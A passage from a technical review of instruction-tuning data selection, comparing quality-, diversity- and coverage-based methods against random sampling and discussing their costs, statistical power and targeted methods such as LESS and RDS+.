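Xia and colleagues concluded that diversity matters more than quality when a pool combines many sources. They based this partly on the results of ZIP and DiverseEvol, which generally did better than the four quality-based methods. They also cited an experiment in which they divided OpenHermes into clusters with k-means and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster, instead of the highest-scoring examples overall.

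| Method | Qwen2-7B, without clusters | Qwen2-7B, with clusters | Llama3-8B, without clusters | Llama3-8B, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 55.5 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 58.02 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Total cross-entropy | 54.0 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 52.5 |

Clustering raised six of the eight scores and lowered two. The largest gain was for cross-entropy on Llama3, from 47.59 to 52.52. On Qwen2, cross-entropy gained 3.2 points, but only because its GSM8K score recovered from 55.0 to 81.1, and its average over the other tests fell.

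Even with clustering, all eight subsets scored below the mean for random samples, so the experiment is weak evidence that diversity itself helps. Clustering may have helped mainly by making the subsets more like random samples, because taking examples from every cluster limits how far a quality score can distort the subset.

The results on WildChat also count against the conclusion, since plain cross-entropy beat DiverseEvol there by 0.7 points with Qwen2 and 2.0 with Llama3. When Xia and colleagues repeated the clustering experiment with 50,000 examples and both pools, clustering raised nine scores and lowered seven. Three of those comparisons are unreliable because the Llama3 scores on WildChat for LESS, IFD and SelectIT are identical on every test at 10,000 and 50,000 examples, which is probably a copying error.

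One other result also favors diversity. With Qwen2, DiverseEvol beat all five random subsets on both pools at both budgets. For a given method and model, this would happen by chance about once in 1,300 tries, so it is unlikely to be chance even allowing for six methods and two models. But on OpenHermes, nearly all of the lead came from IFEval, the benchmark that counts twice. With Llama3, DiverseEvol never beat the best random subset and twice did worse than all five. DiverseEvol seems to have made Qwen2 somewhat better at following checkable instructions, but selection took five to seven days on eight high-end GPUs.

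The team had also changed DiverseEvol because the original method needed too much memory to run. It uses the distance between every pair of examples, which takes more than a terabyte for a million examples. The changed version picks all of each round's examples at once, which may have made the method worse.

Finally, Xia and colleagues selected examples by length within clusters, drawing from each cluster in proportion to its size. They recommend this method as a stable and efficient alternative to random sampling. With 10,000 examples, Llama3 scored 56.2 using data from OpenHermes and 55.5 using data from WildChat, both above every random draw. Qwen2 scored 58.2 and 58.6, both within the range of the random draws.

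The advantage of selecting examples by length was less stable than Xia and colleagues suggest. Llama3 scored 55.4 when trained on 50,000 examples selected this way from OpenHermes, while the random subsets averaged 55.1. They also didn't match the subsets on total tokens. Llama3 was still improving with more data, so the extra tokens may explain why it gained and Qwen2 didn't. They expect the advantage to shrink as base models improve.

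### How large a difference could these tests detect?

Xia and colleagues ran a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups of scores, to check whether any method was significantly better than random sampling. The p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, and they concluded that no method was better than random. That conclusion is too strong, because the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

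The test seems to have compared a method's six scores with the 30 pooled scores from the five random subsets, since this calculation gives p-values close to the published ones. But scores vary widely between benchmarks (for Qwen2, IFEval is in the thirties and GSM8K in the eighties), and this variation hides differences between methods. Beating the average random subset by five points on every benchmark would be a very large improvement in this field, yet with Qwen2 on OpenHermes the p-value would still be about 0.15.

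Comparing overall averages would avoid this problem, but there are too few of them. Even if one selected subset beats all five random subsets, the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, so a single setting could never give a significant result, however good the method was.

The random draws are probably more informative than the test. Across five draws, the standard deviation of the average score was between 0.5 and 0.9 points, depending on the model and pool. If a selected subset varies as much as a random one, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about one point. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only for leads of about two points or more over a single random subset.

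Xia and colleagues also argue that selection methods that work on small pools fail on large ones. They measured each method's lead over random sampling on BBH, first using the pools from the original papers and then using OpenHermes. On OpenHermes, the methods' leads shrank or they scored below random sampling. But the pools differ in content as well as size, and BBH is only one benchmark. Running the methods on smaller pools drawn at random from OpenHermes would test the effect of size directly.

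### More than 60 configurations on one base model

Diddee and Ippolito tested whether a selection method that works in one setting also works in similar ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, Evol-Instruct and FLAN. The selection methods were ChatGPT's grades (as in AlpaGasus), IFD, DEITA and choosing the longest responses. They tried more than 60 configurations and used three random seeds for the baselines.

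They also created a baseline called "strict random" by removing every example that any of the methods had ranked in its top 10,000 and sampling from the rest. In most evaluations, strict random did worse than everything else. So the methods do find useful examples, or at least the examples that none of them ranked highly are worse than average. Ordinary random sampling can still do well because it includes its share of the useful examples.

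The strict baseline is hard to interpret for Dolly, though. The pool has only 15,000 examples, so removing even one method's top 10,000 leaves only 5,000. Any two subsets of 10,000 also share at least half their examples, so we shouldn't expect models trained on them to differ much.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared each selected model's answers with those of a random baseline, with a correction for length. Only DEITA consistently beat the baseline, and its lead shrank as the number of training examples grew from 5,000 to 10,000. The other methods' rankings depended on the setting. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who chose a method from a pilot at the smaller size would have picked the wrong one for the larger. Each comparison used 300 prompts, so some of these reversals may be noise, but the developer would face the same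 noise.

Changing the benchmark changed the ranking too:

- On MMLU, random subsets did worst in every pool. But the scores were very close together. With 1,000 examples, the selected subsets all scored between 34.3% and 35.4%, across three methods and four pools.
- On a wider set of multiple-choice tests that included MMLU, random subsets were competitive, especially at larger budgets. With 10,000 examples from Dolly, all the methods were within about 0.3 points of each other.
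- On IFEval, random subsets were also competitive. Selection helped more clearly at 10,000 examples than at 1,000, the opposite of DEITA's trend on AlpacaEval.
- On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat every subset.

LLMBar deserves little weight here, because accuracy stayed below about 30% on a choice between two responses. The other disagreements are harder to dismiss. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, yet they often favoured different methods. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports a similar conflict on newer models, where IFD scored higher than DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lower on BBH. Diddee and Ippolito conclude that selection may be more useful when a developer knows what the model will be tested on.

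Diddee and Ippolito also looked for a low-compute way to predict which selection method would work. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it needs far less memory. If methods ranked the same under LoRA as under full fine-tuning, developers could compare them with LoRA first. On IFEval, the study found no correlation between LoRA and full fine-tuning results.

### The cost of choosing

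A method that improved results slightly could still be worthwhile if it were cheap. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of each method on a rented machine with eight GPUs, at about $8 an hour, plus fees for ChatGPT where needed. These are the costs of selection alone, compared with the cost of training LLaMA-7B on the whole pool:

| Pool | ChatGPT's grades | IFD | DEITA | Training on the full pool |
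|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | $3.70 | $32.07 | $9.98 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $12.66 | $111.15 | $33.80 | $15.60 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $21.46 | $188.20 | $57.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol-Instruct (196,000) | $50.00 | $427.00 | $130.00 | $216.00 |

Random sampling and selecting the longest responses cost almost nothing. For every pool, IFD cost more than training on all the data, and about seven times as much for Alpaca. DEITA cost about twice as much as full training on three pools and less on Evol-Instruct. Even the cheapest grader saved little. Training on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples should cost about $3, so grading the pool and training on the subset would together cost almost exactly as much as training on the whole pool.

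Selecting fewer examples doesn't reduce the compute needed for selection much, because a method has to score the whole pool before it can pick any. Comparing several methods also increases the total compute quickly.

The figures depend heavily on the software, however. Diddee and Ippolito needed 120 minutes to score 1,000 examples for DEITA with ordinary code and 2 minutes with a faster inference library, and the table uses the faster time. For IFD, they allowed about 16 minutes per 1,000 examples, or 14 hours for Alpaca. Li and colleagues had reported 161 minutes for the same pool with a model of the same size, and 8 minutes with GPT-2, which would cost about a dollar at $8 an hour. The $111 is therefore realistic for someone running the published code, but the method can cost much less.

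Scores can also be reused. With most methods, a company that trains dozens of models on the same pool pays for scoring only once, and it saves money each time it trains on a smaller subset. This applies more to grades and tags than to scores that depend on the model being trained.

Some selection methods become impractical on larger pools. Xia and colleagues needed about seven days to choose 50,000 examples with ZIP, although it uses no GPUs. They gave up on Nuggets, which tests how much each example helps as a demonstration in a prompt, because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

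### Objections to the re-tests

Diddee and Ippolito used only LLaMA-7B, an old and fairly weak base model, which limits how far their results apply to today's models. They chose it because all four methods had used models from that family, so it should have suited the methods. They list the single base model as a limitation, along with the lack of human evaluation.

The pools may also have been too clean for selection to help much. The results of Xia and colleagues offer some support for this. On the noisier WildChat, four of 12 selected subsets beat all the random draws, compared with one of 12 on OpenHermes. But most methods also failed to beat random sampling consistently on Alpaca, which has plenty of visible faults.

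The most serious gap is that Xia and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not test external graders. Their results cover only inexpensive scores, so they don't show whether a strong grader would have done better on the same pools. Diddee and Ippolito did include external graders, and one of these, DEITA, was the most consistent method in their study. MIG, which did well in its inventors' own tests, also relies on DEITA's scorers.

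### Newer base models

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent comparison and introduces a method of the same name. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on 50,000 examples selected from Tülu 3. Their method breaks each example's embedding into a small number of active concepts and looks for a subset that covers as many concepts as possible. It gives more weight to examples with high DEITA quality scores and sets quotas by length. The table also includes CaR, an older method that takes highly rated examples from each cluster.

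| How the subset was chosen | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| ZIP | 43.0 | 54.2 | 51.3 |
| DEITA | 44.1 | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| #InsTag | 43.8 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| IFD | 44.3 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| CaR | 44.5 | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| QDIT | 45.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| MIG | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| Full pool | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |

In this table, 20 of the 24 selected subsets beat the random one, usually by one to three points. This seems to contradict what Xia and colleagues found, but the table has only one random run for each model size, so one unlucky run would make all eight methods look good at that size.

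That probably happened with the largest model. The 8B model trained on random data scored 66.7 on MMLU and 70.4 on GSM8K, while every other 8B run scored between 77 and 79 on MMLU and at least 80 on GSM8K. The 4B model trained on random data did better on both tests, which is hard to explain unless something went wrong with the 8B run. If we replace that run's two scores with typical ones, the random average rises to about 59.3. MIG's lead over random sampling then falls from 3.3 points to 1.4, and DEITA, #InsTag and CaR fall behind random sampling.

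The smaller models don't have this problem, but their gains come mainly from judged tests. As in MIG's own evaluation, checkable and judged tests each make up half of the average. MIG beat random sampling on the checkable tests by 0.5 points with the 1.7B model and 0.3 with the 4B model, and on the judged tests by about 3.5 points with both. H-MSAE had larger leads of 1.7 and 1.0 points on the checkable tests and 4.3 on the judged ones. Its quotas favour longer conversations, and removing the quotas lowered the 1.7B model's average by about a point, so length may explain part of its success.

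Results for individual methods also conflict with the earlier re-tests. DEITA, the most consistent method for Diddee and Ippolito, barely differed from random sampling. The examples it selected averaged slightly lower on its own quality scorer than random ones (3.78 against 3.85), perhaps because its complexity score outweighed its quality score. IFD, one of the worst methods for Xia and colleagues, beat random sampling with all three models. But when Chen and colleagues tested IFD with the same pool and budget, using Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 51.1 and random sampling scored 51.8.

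Whether training starts from a base model or an assistant version can matter as much as the model's family. *CrowdSelect* (2025) tests IFD on Llama-3.2-3B. When training started from the official assistant version, subsets chosen by IFD beat a random subset by about 0.4 points out of ten on MT-Bench, but they lost by 0.1 to 0.2 points when it started from the base model. A method that helps refine an existing assistant may therefore not help build one from a base model.

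Other recent studies also found random sampling hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five difficulty scores and found random subsets consistently competitive and often best. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best single method depended on the task and model size, while random subsets scored within about a point of the full pool on reasoning tests. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many methods did worse than random sampling on pools of millions of examples, though one based on embeddings beat it.

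The best evidence for general-purpose selection now comes from methods like MIG and H-MSAE, which combine a grader with a measure of how much of the pool's content a subset covers. Cui and colleagues trained with three seeds and found that H-MSAE beat MIG by 0.6 to 1.6 points on four base models. On the smallest model, H-MSAE also beat random sampling at every budget they tested, from 10,000 to 100,000.

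## Coverage as an explanation of why random samples do well

A random sample tends to have the same makeup as its pool, while selecting by score can leave out whole kinds of task. This may be why random sampling is so hard to beat. But random samples also miss some kinds of task, especially when the samples are small.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose a skill appears in a share $p$ of the pool's examples. Each draw misses it with probability $1-p$, so a sample of $n$ examples misses it entirely with probability

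$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

(This assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample.)

| Share of the pool | Chance of missing it with 1,000 examples | With 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% |

If a pool has 100 skills that each make up 0.1% of it, a random sample of 1,000 examples will miss about 37 of them, while a random sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include them all. To have a 95% chance of including a given skill, a random sample needs about $3/p$ examples, where $p$ is the skill's share of the pool. For a skill at 0.1%, that is 3,000 examples.

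One example may not be enough to teach a skill, though. LIMA's 13 safety examples didn't produce reliable refusals, and Bianchi and colleagues needed about 100 before harmfulness began to fall. If a skill appears in 0.1% of the pool, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten examples of it, and getting 100 would take a sample of about 100,000. Random sampling is therefore much riskier at LIMA's size than at the 10,000 examples that Xia and colleagues used. A developer who needs a rare skill should add examples of it deliberately.

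Benchmarks may miss these gaps, because a skill that is rare in the pool may also be rare or absent in the tests. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues write in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* that identifying, before an expensive training run, which capabilities a dataset fails to support is a largely unsolved problem.

### How a score can exclude whole regions

A random sample misses rare skills by chance, but a top-$k$ rule can miss common ones every time. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, worked out what happens as the pool grows. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the pool comes from, and suppose a method keeps the fraction $r$ of examples with the best scores. The distribution of the subset then approaches

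$$\nu_r = \frac{1}{r}\,\mu|_{A_r}$$

where $A_r$ is the region of examples that score above the cut-off and $\mu|_{A_r}$ is the part of $\mu$ inside it. Nothing outside that region gets in, however large the pool is. The distribution of a random subset approaches $\mu$ itself.

For almost any score, there is provably some data distribution on which using the score to select a small enough fraction does worse than random sampling, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a distribution in which most of the data does not get the best scores, and real pools may not look like this. In the theorem, performance is also measured on the distribution that the pool came from, including its faults. Excluding a region full of wrong answers may be an improvement.

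Ayed and Hayou also suggest a correction: using part of the budget for a random sample of the rejected examples and giving those more weight in training. Suppose the budget is 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000, and 9,000 go to the top scorers. The other 1,000 represent the 91,000 rejected examples, so each gets 91 times the weight of a top scorer. The correction removes the bias, but it didn't always beat random sampling.

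*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) gives an example of a score excluding a region of the data pool. The pool combined maths problems from GSM8K with general instructions from Dolly, and the method kept the 1,000 examples with the highest estimated influence. In both listed runs, all 1,000 came from GSM8K, while random samples contained 525 and 490 maths problems. Random samples with prompt lengths similar to the selected subset's contained 772 and 844, so some of the imbalance was associated with prompt length. A maths-only subset might suit a maths model, but it has no examples of the other tasks an assistant has to do.

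### Measuring coverage

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger tested the coverage explanation directly in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three multiple-choice datasets that test common sense, using between 1% and 75% of the data. They compared random sampling with five difficulty scores, which select the following examples:

- Perplexity selects responses that the model predicts badly.
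- Confidence selects responses to which the model gives a low average probability over the epochs of training.
- Variability selects responses whose probability changes most between epochs.
- Variance of gradients (VoG) selects examples whose gradients change most during training.
- Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) selects examples where the prompt helps least in predicting the response. This resembles IFD, but it uses two fine-tuned models, one of which never saw the prompts.

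All of these scores except perplexity require training on the full dataset first, which defeats much of the purpose of selection. None consistently beat random sampling, although variability did well on one dataset and VoG on the other two. An earlier abstract of *Rethinking Data Selection* said that difficulty scores always fall behind random selection. The current version says they often fail to outperform it, which fits the results better.

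To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues embedded every example with the base model and divided the pool into clusters with k-means. Let $P(j)$ be the share of the pool in cluster $j$, and $Q(j)$ the share of the subset. They compared the two with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log_2\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log_2\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

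The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the pool and subset have no clusters in common. The base of the logarithm only changes the scale. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, they averaged it over many cluster counts and ten random seeds.

Random subsets had the lowest average divergence for every dataset, model and subset size. Lower divergence also went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 across the six combinations of model and dataset.

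### Problems with the correlation

The correlations combine subsets of different sizes, so size alone could make them look strong. A subset with 75% of the data inevitably resembles the pool more than one with 1%, and it also gives the model more to learn from. Suppose that every larger subset had a lower divergence and a higher accuracy than every smaller one, but the choice of method made no difference at a given size. With six sizes and six methods, the correlation would still be about −0.97. Correlations within each size would be much more informative.

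Random sampling also does well on this measure by construction, because a random subset's expected share in each cluster equals the pool's share. Its first place therefore doesn't help explain its accuracy. The finding that selecting by difficulty score produced less representative subsets is more useful, but those subsets also differed from random ones in other ways. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

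The divergence also differs from what most people would call coverage, because it measures how closely a subset matches the pool's proportions and barely penalises missing something rare. If a pool has 90% of its examples in one cluster and 10% in another, a subset split evenly between the two has a divergence of 0.147. A subset that leaves out the smaller cluster entirely has a lower divergence, 0.052, so it counts as better.

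In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with size by making 36 subsets of the same size, 20,000 examples each. They placed a pool of about 2 million instructions on a two-dimensional map, divided it into a grid, and measured a subset's coverage by the number of squares it occupied. They varied coverage separately from "information depth", which estimates how much each example teaches. They calculated depth by multiplying the average improvement in loss per token after fine-tuning by the number of skills the example needs.

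Coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out examples, and more of either lowered the loss. This is better evidence that coverage matters, because the researchers set the coverage themselves. But the held-out examples were a random sample of the same collection, so a model trained on only part of the map was likely to do worse on them, even if users would never ask about the parts it missed.

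### Are the subsets too narrow or too hard?

Difficulty scores might also fail because the examples they choose are too hard. An older result from image classification points to both problems. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, removed 90% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes:

| How they chose the remaining 10% | Accuracy |
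|---|---|
| Hardest images | 34.0% |
| Evenly across levels of difficulty | 59.4% |
| At random | 79.0% |
| At random after removing the hardest images | 80.6% |
| Evenly across levels of difficulty, after removing the hardest | 85.7% |

The hardest images covered the data less well than random ones, measured by the average distance from a test image to the nearest chosen one. Choosing images across levels of difficulty helped a lot, but it beat random sampling only once the hardest images were removed. Zheng and colleagues note that mislabelled images tend to count as hard.

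*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of hard examples on language models depends on the size of the training set. Removing the hardest tenth of the examples improved accuracy with a small maths training set but reduced it with a larger one. Their explanation is that a few hard examples aren't enough for a model to learn to solve problems like them, and training on them can damage skills it already has. Easy examples are quicker to learn from but prepare the model less well for hard questions.

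This could explain some of random sampling's advantage at small budgets without involving coverage. If narrowness were the whole problem, the easiest examples should do about as badly as the hardest. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each third of a science dataset, and it scored 53.4% on MMLU with the easiest third and 41.2% with the hardest. On one maths dataset, however, the easiest and hardest thirds did about equally badly, at 61.1% and 61.7%, while the middle third reached 68.3%. They measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution, so length may also have affected these results.

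Training on a mix of difficulties may be safest, and a random sample includes whatever range the pool has. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the answers of thousands of models to rate the difficulty of examples in six datasets. They found that training on only easy or only hard data did not give consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty.

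Random sampling may also be hard to beat because of redundancy. If a pool contains many similar examples, almost any reasonable subset may teach the model enough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) rated 62,562 reasoning examples by how well structured the reasoning was. Training on all of them gave an average score of 69.5, as did training on the best-structured quarter, while a random quarter gave 69.0. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points.

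### One example from each cluster

If coverage is what matters, selecting for it directly should work at least as well as random sampling. Pandia and colleagues divided each pool into one cluster for each example they planned to select, then took a random example from each cluster. On the three common-sense datasets, this method did about as well as random sampling and occasionally better, and its results improved more steadily as the number of selected examples grew.

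They had expected this, since random sampling already covers a pool with a single kind of task well. But if both a tie and a win count as support for the explanation, the result isn't much of a test. They therefore tried a more varied pool, 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, where a random sample is more likely to miss something. These are the scores for OLMo 2 7B:

| Test | Subset | 500 examples | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 12,500 | Full pool |
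|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| BBH | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| BBH | One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval | One per cluster | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 45.9 |

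Taking one example per cluster beat random sampling in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. On MMLU it won at every size, but by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. On HumanEval, random sampling won by 4.7 points with 2,500 examples, then lost by 3.8 with 5,000. Random sampling's score fell by more than five points when the data doubled, so chance differences on this test are probably as large as the gaps between the methods. The results slightly favour the clustering method, but they don't show that it reliably beats random sampling.

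Selecting data by difficulty score had more obvious problems at the smallest size. When trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity, the model scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, but 61.6 on MMLU, slightly better than with random examples. With 2,500 examples, it scored 47.2 on BBH. The model trained on 500 examples had probably kept its abilities but stopped giving answers in a usable form. Coverage may matter partly because a very small subset has to include the formats that the tests require.

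Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one. This brought no noticeable gain and sometimes did worse at small budgets. They took this as a sign that coverage explained the method's success, but it could also mean that perplexity is a poor score, as it was in *Superfiltering*.

A different score worked better for Wu, Du and colleagues. Their method divides the map into as many cells as the budget allows and takes the example with the greatest information depth from each. They fine-tuned a maths model on subsets of a pool of 650,000 maths examples. With 20,000 examples chosen this way, the model scored 62.2% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 56.4% for random sampling. With 100,000, the scores were 64.9% and 58.6%. Length may account for part of the gain, because the pool included several sets of long reasoning traces and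 the comparison matched the number of examples but not tokens. Still, it seems too early to conclude that quality scores are useless once a subset has good coverage.

### Representing a pool or rebalancing it

Random sampling aims to represent the pool, while taking one example from each cluster aims to rebalance it. A subset represents the pool if every region keeps its share, $Q(j) = P(j)$, and rebalances it if all $k$ regions get an equal share, $Q(j) = 1/k$. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction between distribution matching and diversification.

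Pandia and colleagues attribute random sampling's success to how well it represents the pool, but their method rebalances the pool's clusters. By their measure of divergence, rebalancing makes a subset worse whenever the clusters differ in size. If their method is better than random sampling on Tülu 3, that would suggest matching the pool's proportions isn't the best aim for that dataset.

The rebalancing is only partial, however, because k-means puts more clusters where there are more examples. In theory, with many clusters, the density of cluster centres is proportional to

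$$f^{\,d/(d+2)}$$

where $f$ is the density of the examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which they vary. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) estimates $d$ at about 11 for OpenHermes embeddings. A region ten times as dense as another would then get about seven times as many centres, so one example per cluster would stay fairly close to the pool's own proportions. *IronViT* (2026), which selects images, reduces the effect of density by repeatedly taking a limited number of examples from each cluster and recomputing the centres.

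The OpenHermes estimate comes from a study that introduces QMAC, a method designed to represent the pool deliberately. QMAC searches for a subset whose embeddings have the same distribution as the pool's, while also raising the average quality score. On 100,000 examples from OpenHermes, it beat random sampling with two models at budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of matching the distribution from the effect of raising quality, but a test on image-and-text data does. In that test, quality alone worked better than matching alone at a budget of 5%, matching alone worked better at 10% and 15%, and combining them worked best at every budget.

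But even QMAC's subset may not simply represent the pool. On a map of the image-and-text data, it looks more evenly spread than a random subset, which the study presents as an improvement. So it is hard to say how much of the gain came from matching the pool and how much from correcting its imbalances.

Whether a subset should match the pool's proportions or balance them depends on where those proportions came from. If they reflect what users ask for, as they might in a log of real conversations, a representative subset puts most of its examples where they will be used. In a mixture of public datasets, the proportions may only reflect how much of each kind of data someone could collect or generate, and a random sample will reproduce them too. Rebalancing could correct this, but it can also fill much of the subset with tasks that hardly anyone needs, and LASER's more balanced subset brought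 no gain over random sampling in the test by Mirza and colleagues. Researchers have tested the effect of proportions without using a score, by comparing uniform with balanced random draws from the earlier Tülu 2 mixture.

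## Selection for known target tasks from pools of millions

The comparison of uniform and balanced draws comes from *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, by Ivison, Zhang and colleagues. They used the full datasets behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two of Ai2's assistants, including the examples Ai2 had cut from the largest datasets. Removing exact duplicates left pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples, respectively.

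Both pools are lopsided. Open Orca, a collection of GPT models' answers to FLAN questions, makes up 71% of the Tülu 2 pool. A uniform draw of 326,000 examples would contain about 230,000 from Open Orca and 5,600 from ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT. A balanced draw, which takes equally from every dataset until the smaller ones run out, would contain about 46,000 from each of these two. Llama-2-7B averaged 47.5 over seven tests after training on balanced draws and 44.5 after training on uniform ones.

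On the Tülu 3 pool, with Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 examples, the averages were almost equal (74.7 and 74.6), but results on individual tests differed a lot. One maths dataset supplies more than half of that pool, and uniform draws did better on GSM8K (81.2 against 76.0), while balanced draws did better on HumanEval (87.2 against 76.4). The right proportions therefore depend on what the model is for, and a developer who knows that can also select individual examples to suit it.

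Targeted selection starts from a query set, which is a few sample questions with answers from the task the model will have to do. It then scores each example in the pool by how much that example should help with those questions. This is easier than choosing data for a general assistant, because the developer does not have to guess what $\mathrm{Perf}$ should measure. LESS, the best-known targeted method, did poorly in the general-purpose re-tests, probably in part because they had no target task.

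### LESS: examples that push the model the same way

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimate how much training on one example would lower the loss on a query. (They are a different group from the Xia and colleagues who ran the re-tests.) Suppose one step of ordinary gradient descent on example $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The loss on a query $v$ then changes by approximately

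$$\ell_v(\theta') - \ell_v(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell_v(\theta),\, \nabla \ell_x(\theta)\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from $x$ also improves the answer to $v$. If they point in opposite directions, it makes that answer worse. The method applies this idea in three steps:

1. It trains the model briefly with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool and saves a checkpoint after each of four epochs.
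2. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient for every query and the parameter update that every pool example would cause under Adam, the usual training algorithm. It multiplies these very long vectors by a random matrix to shrink them to 8,192 numbers each, which roughly preserves the angles between them.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each example's update and the average gradient of each subtask's queries, and adds up the results over the checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. An example's score is its highest similarity to any subtask, and the top 5% of the pool becomes the training set.

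Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. This matters because the gradient of a long response is an average over many tokens and tends to be small, so a plain inner product favoured short examples and gave markedly worse results. With the warm-up in the first step, LESS averaged 49.3 over three tests. With gradients from the untrained base model, it averaged 46.2, barely above random sampling at 46.0.

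The team selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for each of three tests: TyDiQA, BBH and MMLU. TyDiQA has questions in nine languages about a given passage. The query sets were small, with nine questions for TyDiQA, 69 for BBH and 285 for MMLU.

| Model | MMLU: random / LESS / full pool | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
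| Llama-2-13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

Averaged over three seeds, LESS beat random sampling in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full pool in five. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients also beat random data for the other two models, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the selection for each model.

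Gradient similarity can identify examples of the same task that text similarity misses. For a Bengali question about a passage, two methods that need less compute returned Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS, which compares gradients, returned an English example that also required answering from a passage.

Like other methods that score each example separately, LESS doesn't penalise duplicates. It also takes a lot of compute. Scoring the 270,000 examples took about 54 hours on one A100 GPU, though the stored gradients can be reused for any number of later tasks.

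### RDS+: examples that look alike to the model

One of the methods that LESS beat was representation-based data selection (RDS), which compares the model's internal representations of two texts. RDS did worse than random sampling on all three tests. Ivison and colleagues revived it in a modified form called RDS+.

A language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token. RDS+ runs the base model over each example, takes the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$ from the last layer, and averages them with more weight on later tokens:

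$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

For a text of four tokens the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because each hidden state reflects only the text up to that point, so later states capture more of the example. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between every query and every example in the pool.

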